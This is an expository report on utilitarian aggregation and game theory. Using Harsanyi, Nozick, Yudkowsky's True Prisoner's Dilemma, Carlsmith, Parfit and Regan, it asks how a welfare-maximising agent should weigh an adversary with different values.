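# Whether a welfare-maximising agent can be trusted to choose well against an adversary with different values

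## The question and the concepts it needs

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which ranks acts by the total good they produce for everyone they affect. An agent acting alone can list the available acts, estimate the welfare each would produce, and choose the act with the highest estimate. This procedure gets harder when the value of each act also depends on what a second decision-maker does, and that decision-maker ranks the outcomes by something other than welfare.

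In this report, an adversary is a second decision-maker whose aims differ from the agent's, whether or not it is hostile. A rival bidder or a negotiating partner can be one.

Whether to trust a welfare-maximising agent against an adversary with different values involves three questions. The first is whether the agent can assume that the adversary wants what it wants. If it can't, the second question is how to model the conflict between them, which is mostly a matter for game theory. The third is whether a designer should let the agent act on its own result, even when it has a good model and has calculated the best action.

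### Consequentialism and the welfare function

Calling an agent "consequentialist" does not settle whose welfare it will count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry splits classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, and a theorist can accept many of them while rejecting others. One is maximising, which requires the best available consequences, not merely satisfactory ones. Another is equal consideration, under which a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. A third is agent-neutrality, which means that the ranking of outcomes does not depend on who ranks them. On the broader definitions, even an egoist, who judges acts solely by their consequences for himself, is a consequentialist.

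The term "consequence" also needs defining. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, the economist Peter Hammond (1992) would let it cover anything of ethical relevance. He accepts that this makes consequentialism a tautology until someone specifies what counts as ethically relevant, and he would rather debate what to include.

The agent at issue here has a definite formula. A welfare function, W, combines the welfare of several parties into one number, usually by a weighted sum. With two parties it is

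W = (agent's welfare) + λ × (adversary's welfare)

where λ is the weight on the adversary's satisfaction. A welfare-maximiser picks the act with the highest expected W. Classic utilitarians judged acts by their actual consequences, but an agent that has to choose in advance has only expectations to go on.

### Utility numbers and the problem of adding them

A utility function ranks outcomes with numbers that represent everything an agent cares about. Ordinal utilities show only the order of the agent's preferences. Adding utilities requires cardinal ones, which also show how much better one outcome is than another. The standard way to get cardinal utilities is to look at choices between gambles.

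Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the method with fruit. Someone likes bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least. The banana is assigned a utility of 1 and the coconut 0. If she is indifferent between a sure strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), the strawberry gets 0.7. The method works for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms. She can compare any two prospects (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two others does not reverse her preference between them (independence). No prospect is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity). Such a person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

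The endpoints of the scale were arbitrary, though. Multiplying all her numbers by ten, or adding six to each, would leave the preferences they represent unchanged. This doesn't matter when she is choosing only for herself, but it means we can't simply add her numbers to somebody else's.

Adding different people's utilities requires an interpersonal comparison, which measures one party's gain and another's loss on a common scale. Suppose Jones wants something done and Smith wants it not done. Asking each what he would choose reveals what he prefers, but not whose preference is stronger. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, specified which comparisons a utilitarian needs. She has to compare differences in utility, such as how much more one friend than another would gain from a spare concert ticket. She does not have to compare levels of utility, because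 where each person's zero lies does not affect her choice.

Many economists reject interpersonal comparisons of utility altogether, arguing that nobody has access to another person's mind. Harsanyi thought this objection exaggerated for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. He expected significant errors when people judge others from a very different background, but such errors do not make the comparisons meaningless. Ng also defends the comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, because he considers them indispensable for questions of equality and distribution.

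### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The main argument for making W a sum of people's welfare, rather than a product or the welfare of whoever is worst off, is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem assumes that each individual's preferences over gambles satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that so do the preferences of an observer who ranks outcomes from a moral standpoint. It also assumes Pareto indifference, which means that the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that the observer's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant. Mongin (1994) writes this as u = Σaᵢuᵢ + b.

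Addition does not appear in any of the premises, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof shows where it comes from. Their version uses two people, Ann and Bob, each with a personal scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). On the observer's scale, an outcome has value 0 if both are at their worst and 1 if both are at their best. The aim is to find x, the moral value of an outcome that puts Ann at a and Bob at s.

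Two coin tosses can give Ann and Bob the same individual odds but combine their outcomes differently. In the first, heads gives Ann a and Bob s, and tails gives both their worst outcomes. In the second, heads gives Ann a and Bob his worst outcome, and tails gives Ann her worst outcome and Bob s. Since each person faces the same odds in both tosses, each is indifferent between them, and by the Pareto condition the two tosses are equally good.

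The gamble that ties their fortunes together is worth ½x. To value the other gamble, let w be the moral value of Ann at her best with Bob at his worst, and v the value of the reverse. Ann is indifferent between a for certain and a probability a of her best outcome, and Bob is unaffected, so putting Ann alone at a is worth a × w. By the same reasoning, putting Bob alone at s is worth s × v. This second gamble is therefore worth ½(aw + sv), and setting the two values equal gives x = aw + sv. This weighted sum, with w and v as the weights, follows from the arithmetic of probability.

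The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* puts an artificial agent in the observer's place. (CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal about what a benevolent AI should aim at.) An agent that satisfies the axioms and respects unanimity among a set of people maximises some weighted sum of their utility functions.

Harsanyi's proof does not fix the weights. Under the 1955 premises they need not be positive, so an observer who took pleasure in the adversary's frustration could satisfy the conditions. Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate, roughly that a change which someone prefers and nobody opposes is an improvement. Equal weights also require well-being to be comparable between people, and a principle of impartiality under which swapping who has which level of well-being makes no moral difference. Harsanyi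 held that anyone who meets the conditions must act as if making interpersonal comparisons. Philosophers still dispute whether the theorem presupposes such comparisons, implies them or does neither, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk favour "neither".

Several of the premises can be disputed. The step with the two coins treats a shared fate and a split fate as equally good, and someone who minds inequality between Ann and Bob may well reject it. Some philosophers accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but not for gambles, and others reject the independence axiom. The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can go with any outcome for Bob, which Harsanyi left unstated until 1992. Mongin and Pivato (2018) find that Harsanyi's results hold under risk, where the probabilities are given, but do not extend to uncertainty, where people may assign different ones. This limit matters in a conflict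 because two opponents will often disagree about what is likely.

The best-known objection, made by Amartya Sen and taken up by Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), is that the theorem has little to do with utilitarianism. It adds up utilities derived from choices between gambles, whereas a utilitarian wants to add up well-being, and the two can differ. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Giving two people five units of well-being each then produces a total utility of about 4.5, while giving one person ten and the other none produces about 3.2. A utilitarian would rank the outcomes equally because total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection and say the argument needs another premise, that utility rises linearly with well-being. Hammond instead gives up the link with happiness and lets a person's welfare number stand for whatever ought to guide decisions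 that affect only that person.

The remaining case for a weighted sum of welfare is conditional. It gives an agent a reason to add up different parties' welfare but doesn't determine how much weight an adversary's welfare should get.

### Material payoffs and utility functions

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its most familiar example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes two bank robbers held in separate cells. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both stayed silent than if they both confessed.

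The story assumes that each robber cares much more about personal freedom than about the accomplice. The prison sentences are material payoffs, which are what each party gets for itself, leaving aside any concern for others. A utility function includes that concern. If Tanya cared about Cinque's freedom as much as her own, the prosecutor's offer and the sentences would be the same, but she would rank the four outcomes differently and would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

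People sometimes confuse material payoffs with utilities. If they treat the prison sentences in the prisoner's dilemma as utilities, they will conclude that any rational prisoner must confess, whatever she cares about. Others make the reverse mistake and tell an agent to add concern for the other party to her utilities, which counts that party twice because the utilities already include that concern.

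Harsanyi's 1955 paper draws a related distinction between a person's ethical preferences and his subjective ones. A man may morally disapprove of an income distribution that favours him, and still prefer it and even fight for it. An adversary could therefore agree with every number in the agent's W as a moral judgement and still act against it, because the adversary's own utility function differs from W.

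A player's best reply is the act that gives them the highest utility, given what the other player does. An act is strictly dominant if it is better than every alternative whatever the other player does, and weakly dominant if it is never worse and sometimes better. A player with a strictly dominant act does not need to predict what the other player will do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own act. Nash proved that every game with finitely many combinations of acts has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory and Ethics*, 2021).

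None of these definitions requires comparing one player's numbers with another's. A game theorist can solve the robbers' problem knowing only how each robber ranks the outcomes. A welfare-maximiser needs more than these rankings because it has to add the players' numbers together.

### The example game

In a simple game, an agent and an adversary each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 5. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both defect, each gets 2. These are material payoffs, and for two self-interested players they form a prisoner's dilemma. The game is not zero-sum, because the players' combined payoff varies and one side's gain is not always the other's loss.

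We can convert it by assuming that each party's welfare equals its material payoff, that both payoffs are on the same scale, and that λ is 1. The welfare total is then the sum of the two payoffs.

| Agent | Adversary | Agent's payoff | Adversary's payoff | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Defects | Defects | 2 | 2 | 4 |

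A welfare-maximiser looks only at the last column. Cooperation is strictly dominant for it, because cooperating yields 10, compared with 8 for defecting, if the adversary cooperates, and 8, compared with 4, if the adversary defects.

That result depends on the common scale. Dividing the adversary's payoffs by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, but the four totals, from top to bottom, become 5.5, 0.8, 8 and 2.2. Defecting now gives the welfare-maximiser a higher total than cooperating in both cases (8 against 5.5, and 2.2 against 0.8). So an error in the interpersonal comparison can reverse the agent's choice even when it has every preference right.

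An adversary who cares only about its own payoff is immune to this sort of error. It gets 8 rather than 5 by defecting against a cooperator, and 2 rather than 0 by defecting against a defector, so defection is strictly dominant for it on either scale. With the original numbers, the only Nash equilibrium has the agent cooperating and the adversary defecting. Total welfare is then 8, all of which goes to the adversary.

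## Whether the adversary's satisfaction counts as welfare

In the example game, the welfare-maximiser lets the adversary take all 8 units because it counts the adversary's gains at full weight (λ = 1). A lower λ can change its choice, and some kinds of satisfaction may deserve a lower weight or none.

### How the agent's choice depends on λ

If the agent expects the adversary to cooperate, cooperating gives W = 5 + 5λ and defecting gives W = 8, because the adversary then gets nothing. The agent therefore cooperates only if λ exceeds 0.6. If it expects the adversary to defect, cooperating gives 8λ and defecting gives 2 + 2λ, so it cooperates only if λ exceeds 1/3.

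The thresholds differ because the ratio of the agent's gain from defecting to the adversary's loss depends on whether the adversary cooperates. If the adversary cooperates, the agent gains 3 by defecting and the adversary loses 5, a ratio of 0.6. If the adversary defects, the agent gains 2 and the adversary loses 6, a ratio of 1/3.

Between the two thresholds the agent has no dominant act, and its best reply is the opposite of what the adversary does. At λ = 0.5 it defects against a cooperator (8 versus 7.5) and cooperates with a defector (4 versus 3). If the agent assigns probability p to the adversary cooperating, it cooperates when λ exceeds (2 + p)/(6 − p). At λ = 0.5, it cooperates when p is below 2/3, so becoming more confident that the adversary will cooperate can lead the agent to defect.

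Against an adversary that cares only about its own payoff, just the lower threshold matters, since such an adversary always defects. With λ above 1/3, the agent cooperates and ends with nothing while the adversary gets 8. With λ below 1/3, both defect and each gets 2. Lowering λ protects the agent's own payoff, but it cuts the combined payoff from 8 to 4. (In a zero-sum game, λ = 1 would leave the agent indifferent between all outcomes, because gains and losses cancel.)

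### What three theories of welfare imply

The agent can't apply λ until it knows what the adversary's welfare consists of. Three example adversaries show how theories of welfare differ. The first wants as many paperclips as possible, a stock example in writing about artificial intelligence of a capable agent with a goal that seems pointless to people. The second wants revenge, and the third wants someone else to suffer.

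Hedonists hold that welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain. Ng (1990) argues for this view in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*. He thinks nothing matters morally in a world that never contains a conscious being, or in one whose inhabitants perceive things but can never feel happy or miserable. He concludes that in a world with feeling beings, what matters is ultimately the effect on their feelings, because anything that mattered independently of feelings would also have to matter in a world without them. This last step is open to question. Someone could hold that knowledge, for example, has value only in the lives of beings who can feel, without holding that its value lies in the feelings it causes.

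On Ng's view, a paperclip-seeking adversary that feels nothing has no welfare. The second term of W is then zero whatever λ is, and the agent should defect in the example game, just as a selfish player would. If the adversary enjoys having paperclips, its enjoyment counts as much as anyone's. The pleasure of the avenger and of the sadist also counts equally, though the agent has to weigh the victim's pain against it.

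Under hedonism, what an adversary wants can also differ from what benefits it. Ng imagines someone who expects a happy life even under foreign occupation but volunteers for a mission that is certain to kill him. He is not maximising his own welfare, so an agent that inferred his welfare from his choices would badly misjudge it.

Another of Ng's reasons for adding up happiness rather than preferences is that many preferences already include concern for others. He writes his own utility as his welfare plus a fraction, a, of everyone else's. Suppose an adversary has a welfare of 4, its only ally has a welfare of 10, and a is 0.5. The adversary's utility is then 9. Adding the ally's 10 gives 19, although the two have only 14 units of welfare between them. The total is too high because it counts the ally's welfare one and a half times. An adversary fighting for a large group would distort the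 total much more.

According to the preference theory, welfare is getting what one wants. Harsanyi defends this theory in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). His principle of "preference autonomy" is that a person's own preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for that person. He thinks hedonism rests on outdated psychology. When he gives a friend a present, for example, his main aim is to please the friend, and any pleasure of his own is secondary.

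In this theory's simplest form, all three adversaries gain welfare when they get what they want, even a paperclip-seeker that feels nothing. Harsanyi narrowed the theory by counting only "true" preferences, which are those a person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm state of mind. This may exclude some desires for revenge, since an avenger who has blamed the wrong man would drop the plan on learning the truth. It does less to exclude the other two adversaries' preferences, because a paperclip-seeker could know all the facts and still want more paperclips, and a sadist could want others to suffer without being mistaken about anything.

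Objective-list theories say that certain things are good for someone whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. The closest view in Harsanyi's essay is the philosopher G. E. Moore's, who valued "mental states of intrinsic worth", such as those involved in science, art and friendship. On such a list, the adversary gains no welfare from paperclips, revenge or cruelty, but it still gains welfare from its friendships and knowledge, so the agent can't ignore it altogether.

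Harsanyi objected that Moore had no clear criterion for which mental states belong on the list, and no proof that people who don't pursue them ought to. Ng attacks one of the usual entries, knowledge. He imagines a rich people and a poor people on planets light years apart, unable to help or teach each other. If they learned of each other, the rich would be distressed that they could not help, and the poor would be distressed by the comparison. Ng concludes that this knowledge would be bad. A defender of the list can answer that the knowledge is good in itself but outweighed by the misery it causes. The lack of a clear criterion is a bigger problem when the adversary is not human, because a list based on human lives may leave out whatever makes the adversary's life go well.

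As Hammond argues, choosing among these theories is an ethical question, and studying the adversary's tastes or happiness can't settle it. Two welfare-maximisers who answer it differently have different utility functions, and so can be each other's adversaries.

### Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences

A person's true preferences, meaning those they would have if fully informed and thinking clearly, can still be cruel. Harsanyi therefore excluded "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the welfare sum.

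Harsanyi took the basis of utilitarian morality to be a general goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt a third party out of spite. The spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count towards social utility. The agent should therefore still care whether a malicious adversary is hungry or in pain. Harsanyi acknowledged that the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart took the contrary view.

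Excluding malicious satisfaction from welfare makes the agent less willing to accept exploitation, but doesn't necessarily stop it. Suppose, in a variant of the example game, that when the adversary defects against a cooperator, only 5 of its 8 units are material gain and the other 3 are satisfaction at the agent's loss. The adversary's own utilities haven't changed, so it still defects. The agent now counts 5λ for cooperating with a defector, against 2 + 2λ for defecting, so the threshold above which it cooperates rises from λ = 1/3 to λ = 2/3. A welfare-maximiser with λ = 1 still cooperates, for a total of 5 against 4.

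One of two difficulties Sen and Williams raise is measurement. The method of gambles assigns numbers to a person's preferences as a consistent whole, and those numbers may no longer hold if some of the preferences are removed. A company might want a contract both for the money and for the pleasure of ruining a rival. If it can't win the contract without ruining the rival, its choices between gambles on the contract give a single number for both motives, which doesn't show how much to subtract for malice.

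The other difficulty is saying which preferences are antisocial. Sen and Williams presume that Harsanyi did not mean every preference whose satisfaction frustrates someone else's, since that would rule out ordinary competition. If he meant preferences directed against other people's preferences, he would also exclude many moral attitudes, including his own objection to envy. Sen and Williams conclude that the exclusion rests on a moral judgement that no formal test will capture. Harsanyi admitted part of this. He hoped for a general theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests, but noted that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, whom he credited with the distinction, had offered no clear criterion for it.

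I think the second difficulty is more serious for an agent facing an adversary, because the agent has to classify the adversary's motives while competing against it.

 

The exclusion also doesn't apply to the paperclip-seeker, since it bears nobody any ill will. In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick assumes that hunting animals merely for fun is wrong, and asks whether that is because the fun comes from the chase and the killing. He then imagines a man who loves swinging a baseball bat, but whose only place to swing it has a cow standing in front. The man gets no pleasure from smashing the cow's skull, which is only a side effect of a good swing. Anyone who still thinks he should not swing is objecting to something other than malice. An adversary that destroys a town to get the metal beneath it is in the same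 position as the batter.

Some preferences about other people may not deserve full weight, even though they aren't malicious. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. His second desire is stronger, but it need not matter more morally, because what Ms B reads is her own affair. An agent that weighs preferences by intensity alone cannot separate a desire's strength from its moral importance.

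### Nozick's utility monster

Malicious satisfactions are a problem because they seem to deserve no weight. Nozick's utility monster raises the opposite problem, because its satisfactions are unobjectionable but enormous. Whenever people sacrifice something to it, it gains far more utility than they lose. Maximising total utility therefore seems to require sacrificing everyone to it, which Nozick considers unacceptable.

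Multiplying the adversary's welfare in the example game by ten makes the adversary a small utility monster. With λ = 1, the total is 55 if both cooperate and 80 if the agent cooperates and the adversary defects. If the agent defects, the total is 8 against a cooperator and 22 against a defector. The agent still cooperates whatever the adversary does, but it now ranks its own exploitation above mutual cooperation, which it previously ranked highest.

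This can happen with a multiplier far below ten. When the adversary switches from cooperating to defecting against a cooperator, it gains 3 of its original units and the agent loses 5, so the switch raises W if the multiplier is above 5/3.

Neither of Harsanyi's filters helps here, because the monster can be well informed and free of malice. Reducing λ helps only up to a point, because for any positive λ, a monster that gains enough will still outweigh everyone else. Perhaps no human gains so much more than others from the same resources, but an adversary need not be human.

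Nozick's own alternative is a side constraint, a limit on what one may do to a person regardless of the effect on total welfare. He also considers a mixed position that maximises the happiness of all living beings but forbids sacrificing humans for it. This would protect people from a nonhuman monster, but Nozick worries that it makes animals too subordinate to people, since people might themselves be "utility devourers" who always gain more from an animal's sacrifice than the animal loses. He also asks whether one may cause a person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. Anyone who proposes to give nonhuman adversaries a lower status as a class has to answer the same questions.

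### Yudkowsky's True Prisoner's Dilemma

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued that the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma misleads people. To follow it, they must imagine being wholly selfish, which he thought they can no more do than jurors can forget an outcome they have been told to disregard. Most people feel some sympathy for the other prisoner, so the situation they imagine is not a prisoner's dilemma.

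Yudkowsky's remedy, the True Prisoner's Dilemma, keeps the structure of the game but replaces the players. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humans can produce the substance only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which can use it to make paperclips. Each side has one chance to seize an extra share, but doing so destroys some of the supply. The two sides have never interacted before and never will again. The paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips in its own universe, and it feels no pleasure, pain or sense of betrayal.

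| Humans | Paperclip maximiser | Lives saved | Paperclips made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperates | 2 billion | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defects | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperates | 3 billion | 0 |
| Defect | Defects | 1 billion | 1 |

Whatever the paperclip maximiser does, the humans save another billion lives by defecting, but two fewer paperclips are made. Yet both sides do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Someone who cares about the sick actually has these preferences, whereas people given the usual story could only pretend to have them.

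In the story of the two robbers, concern for the accomplice removes the dilemma because defection hurts the accomplice. In Yudkowsky's version, the human player is already acting out of concern for others, which is a reason to defect. Whether the paperclip maximiser cooperates or defects, concern for it as well would make cooperation the better reply only if a paperclip were worth more than half a billion lives.

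One early commenter objected that game theory textbooks already define payoffs to include everything a player cares about. Yudkowsky replied that the definition makes little impression on people until they see a case where the payoffs really do represent their preferences. He left open whether the humans should defect.

The case is decisive only on some theories of welfare. A hedonist can ignore the paperclips because the maximiser feels nothing. A preference theorist has to consider how strongly the maximiser wants them. If it wants them strongly enough, it is a utility monster and the agent should cooperate. Most people's confidence that the humans have more at stake therefore depends on which satisfactions they think count.

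### Carlsmith on agents with different values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks discussions of paperclip maximisers can make it too easy to give their preferences no weight. He rejects pure preference utilitarianism, partly because of what it implies about paperclippers and sadists, but he holds that other agents' preferences have some intrinsic weight. If aliens don't want to be killed, he thinks that is itself a reason not to kill them, even if their values are nothing like ours. He would also help such agents achieve their own goals when this requires little sacrifice.

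Carlsmith separates strange aims from bad conduct by imagining humans who love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, and they spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. A liberal society would ordinarily leave them alone, as it does people who collect stamps or watch bad television. A utilitarian could object to all of these hobbies, since the same resources would produce more welfare elsewhere.

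Carlsmith's tolerance depends on whether agents respect one another's boundaries, such as their bodies, homes and property. Paperclip-lovers who kill people for raw materials violate those boundaries, and others may use force to stop them. Torture is wrong even in the torturer's own home. But a powerful visitor should probably leave a peaceful paperclip-making civilisation mostly alone if it contains no suffering and little happiness.

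Carlsmith tentatively extends this to agents that may not be conscious, which puts him at odds with Ng. He doubts that so much in morality should depend on current concepts of consciousness. He imagines aliens who deny that humans matter because human minds lack some feature the aliens prize. Humans would think this a poor reason for mistreating them, and he suspects that human tests for consciousness could be just as parochial.

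Carlsmith also warns against excluding agents merely because their values would make the future worse by one's own standards. He considers the proposal to have an AI act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, and asks why it should include only humans if AIs with moral standing already share the world with them. Excluding those AIs because their values differ would also justify excluding many humans and, taken to the extreme, everyone but the programmers.

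He does not claim that respect makes the aims worthwhile. Even if the paperclip-lovers became dominant by fair means, he would regard turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips as a catastrophic waste. He thinks people may compete to prevent this, but without the violence that would be justified against an invader.

This leaves the best reply in Yudkowsky's game unchanged unless the weight on paperclips is enormous. Nobody in that game owns the disputed substance, and Carlsmith's argument matters more where the agent could increase W by taking what belongs to a peaceful adversary. A small positive λ would not protect the adversary there, because a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh the adversary's loss. Protecting the adversary requires a limit on what the agent may do, and an agent that observes such a limit no longer simply maximises W.

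## When the agent and its adversary have the same utility function

A welfare-maximiser that gives its adversary's satisfaction full weight can still want different outcomes from the adversary, because the adversary's utility is only part of the sum it maximises. In the example game with λ = 1, the agent ranks mutual cooperation first because the total is 10. The adversary ranks defecting against a cooperator first because that gives it 8, compared with 5 from mutual cooperation. The worst outcome for the agent is mutual defection (a total of 4), while the worst for the adversary is cooperating with a defector (a payoff of 0).

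A larger λ brings the agent's ranking closer to the adversary's, and once λ exceeds 3, the agent ranks all four outcomes as the adversary does. Their utility functions still differ, because the two would disagree about some gambles between those outcomes. The agent would also be giving its own welfare less than a third of the weight it gives the adversary's.

Mutual concern doesn't guarantee shared aims either. If each party gives the other's payoff half the weight of its own, each ranks its own unilateral defection (8) above mutual cooperation (7.5). Even great concern for the other party can produce conflict. Almeida (1999), in *Too Much (And Not Enough) of a Good Thing*, describes two people who each put 80% of the weight on the other's payoff and 20% on their own. If both cooperate, each gets 3.5, and if both defect, each gets 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator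 gets 5. Two selfish players would both cooperate, but each altruist prefers to defect whether the other cooperates (a weighted payoff of 4 against 3.5) or defects (3 against 1). So both defect, and each gets 3 instead of 3.5.

### The conditions for a shared function

Two agents have the same utility function if both maximise W and agree on what welfare is, how much weight each person's welfare gets, and what scale to use for comparing one person's gains with another's losses.

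The agent and its adversary have the same utility function only if both give the agent's welfare the same weight relative to the adversary's. If the agent counts the adversary's welfare at half its own, for example, the adversary must count the agent's welfare at double its own. If a is the agent's welfare and b the adversary's, the agent then maximises a + 0.5b and the adversary maximises 2a + b, which is the same function multiplied by two. The simplest way to meet this condition is for both to weight a and b equally.

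A game in which all players have the same utility function is a common-interest game. The example game becomes one if both players use the total payoffs of 10, 8, 8 and 4 as their utilities. Cooperation is then strictly dominant for both, so they both cooperate and the total is 10.

A disagreement about scale alone can undo this. Suppose both parties are sincere welfare-maximisers with equal weights, but the agent believes the other party's payoffs represent only a tenth as much welfare as the other party thinks. The agent then defects whatever the other party does, while the other party always cooperates. The agent ends with 8 and the other party with nothing. A selfish player would have made the same choice, so the other party can't tell from this one act whether the agent is selfish or sincerely measures welfare differently.

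Two agents who share W agree on how good each outcome is, but they may disagree about how likely an act is to produce it. To agree on which act is best, they also need the same beliefs.

### Parfit on theories with common aims

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that common aims have an advantage over separate ones. Consequentialism gives everyone the aim of making outcomes as good as possible, while the Self-interest Theory gives each person the aim of making his own life go as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who successfully follow the Self-interest Theory both confess, and each is certain to do worse by that theory's own standard than if neither had followed it. Parfit calls such a theory directly collectively self-defeating.

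He argues that this can't happen to consequentialism. If everyone's acts together produce the best possible outcome, nobody could have improved it by acting differently, so each person has done what consequentialism requires. Reaching the best outcome therefore never requires anyone to disobey the theory. The argument also covers theories that value things besides welfare, such as just distribution, as long as everyone who accepts the theory ranks outcomes the same way.

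It doesn't follow that people who obey consequentialism will reach the best outcome. Parfit imagines two people who each choose among three acts:

| | You do (1) | You do (2) | You do (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I do (1)** | Third-best | Bad | Bad |
| **I do (2)** | Bad | Second-best | Equal-best |
| **I do (3)** | Bad | Equal-best | Bad |

If both do (1), both have followed consequentialism, since either would have made things worse by switching alone. If both do (2), neither has followed it, since either could have improved the outcome by switching to (3). So two people who follow consequentialism can produce a worse outcome than two people who don't.

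Parfit at first called a theory self-defeating if things would go worse when everyone followed it than when no one did, and by that definition this case counts against consequentialism. He revised the definition because the two people would also have followed the theory if they had reached one of the best outcomes. He concluded that consequentialism is "indeterminate" here, because it steers people neither towards the best outcomes nor away from them. He thought this was a lesser objection, which consequentialists could partly answer.

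The argument is about people who succeed in doing the best act available to them, so it doesn't rule out bad outcomes from mistaken estimates. Parfit also accepted that people always disposed to aim at the best outcome might produce worse results than people with other motives.

### A matching game with two right answers

A simpler game shows how serious the indeterminacy can be. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) gives two agents, Whiff and Poof, a button each. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither pushes, and 0 if only one pushes. Neither agent can influence the other's choice.

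By act utilitarian standards, both agents act rightly if both push, but also if neither does, because pushing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0. Two perfect act utilitarians with the same utility function can therefore end up with 6 when 10 was available. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a case of this kind in 1965, and D. H. Hodgson discussed another in 1967. Game theorists now call the game Hi-Lo, a name that Sugden credits to Michael Bacharach.

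Most people's first reaction is that Whiff and Poof should both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended act utilitarianism along these lines, arguing that rational, well-meaning players who know they are on the same side will choose the acts that lead to the highest total. Regan agrees that pushing is sensible, but points out that Mackie's argument never uses the act utilitarian principle, which requires Whiff to do whatever is best given what Poof does. So if Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, Whiff shouldn't push either.

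Another defence is that, by symmetry, the theory must require the same act of Whiff and Poof because they are in identical positions, and the better of the two matching outcomes is the one where both push. Regan answers with a case where the result is worth 3 if both push, 4 if only one pushes, and 0 if neither does. By the symmetry argument, both should push, for a total of 3. But each would then be acting wrongly, since holding back alone would have raised the total to 4. So act utilitarianism here requires two identically placed people to do different things.

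Regan judges acts by their actual consequences, but an agent that maximises expected welfare needs a probability, p, that the other agent will push. Pushing is worth 10p and holding back is worth 6(1 − p), so the agent should push if p is above 3/8. Two agents who both start above that figure will get 10, while two who both start below it will get 6, and either result will confirm what they expected. W doesn't determine p, which depends partly on what the other agent expects. Bailey (1997), in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, concludes more generally that without some knowledge of how others are likely to act, an individual can't work out what to do from the principle of utility. He looks to social institutions to supply that knowledge and to give individuals specific responsibilities.

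Equal concern for both players can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a matching game. If mutual defection in the example game gave each player 4.5 instead of 2, selfish players would still face a prisoner's dilemma. The total would be 10 if both cooperated, 8 if only one did and 9 if neither did. Cooperation would no longer be dominant for a welfare-maximiser, because the best reply to a defector would be to defect. Two welfare-maximisers could therefore get stuck in mutual defection, with a total of 9 instead of 10.

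Almeida found the same problem in a dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 3, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players weight their own and the other's payoffs equally, they share a utility function that assigns 4 to mutual cooperation, 3 to mutual defection and 2.5 to a mixed result, but they may still both defect. If each instead puts 61% of the weight on the other's payoff, they are certain to cooperate, although their utility functions differ. A shared utility function is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the best joint result.

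Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our "Best"?*, gives a case with larger stakes. Henry, a recent graduate, wants to do as much good as possible. An organisation he trusts tells him that political reform would be immensely valuable but would take many people, so he would do more good by earning money to give to effective charities. Then he realises that many equally talented and committed graduates have received the same advice. If they had all gone into politics, they would probably have achieved reform and done more good than all their donations did. Each graduate reasoned correctly about their own options, but the advice helped to keep reform from getting the people it needed.

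Hayward concludes that people have reasons to do the best they can individually and also "team-reasons", which depend on what a group can achieve. This explains what is wrong with the collective result, but Henry still doesn't know what the others will do. If he alone acts on team-reasons, he gives up his donations and gets no reform.

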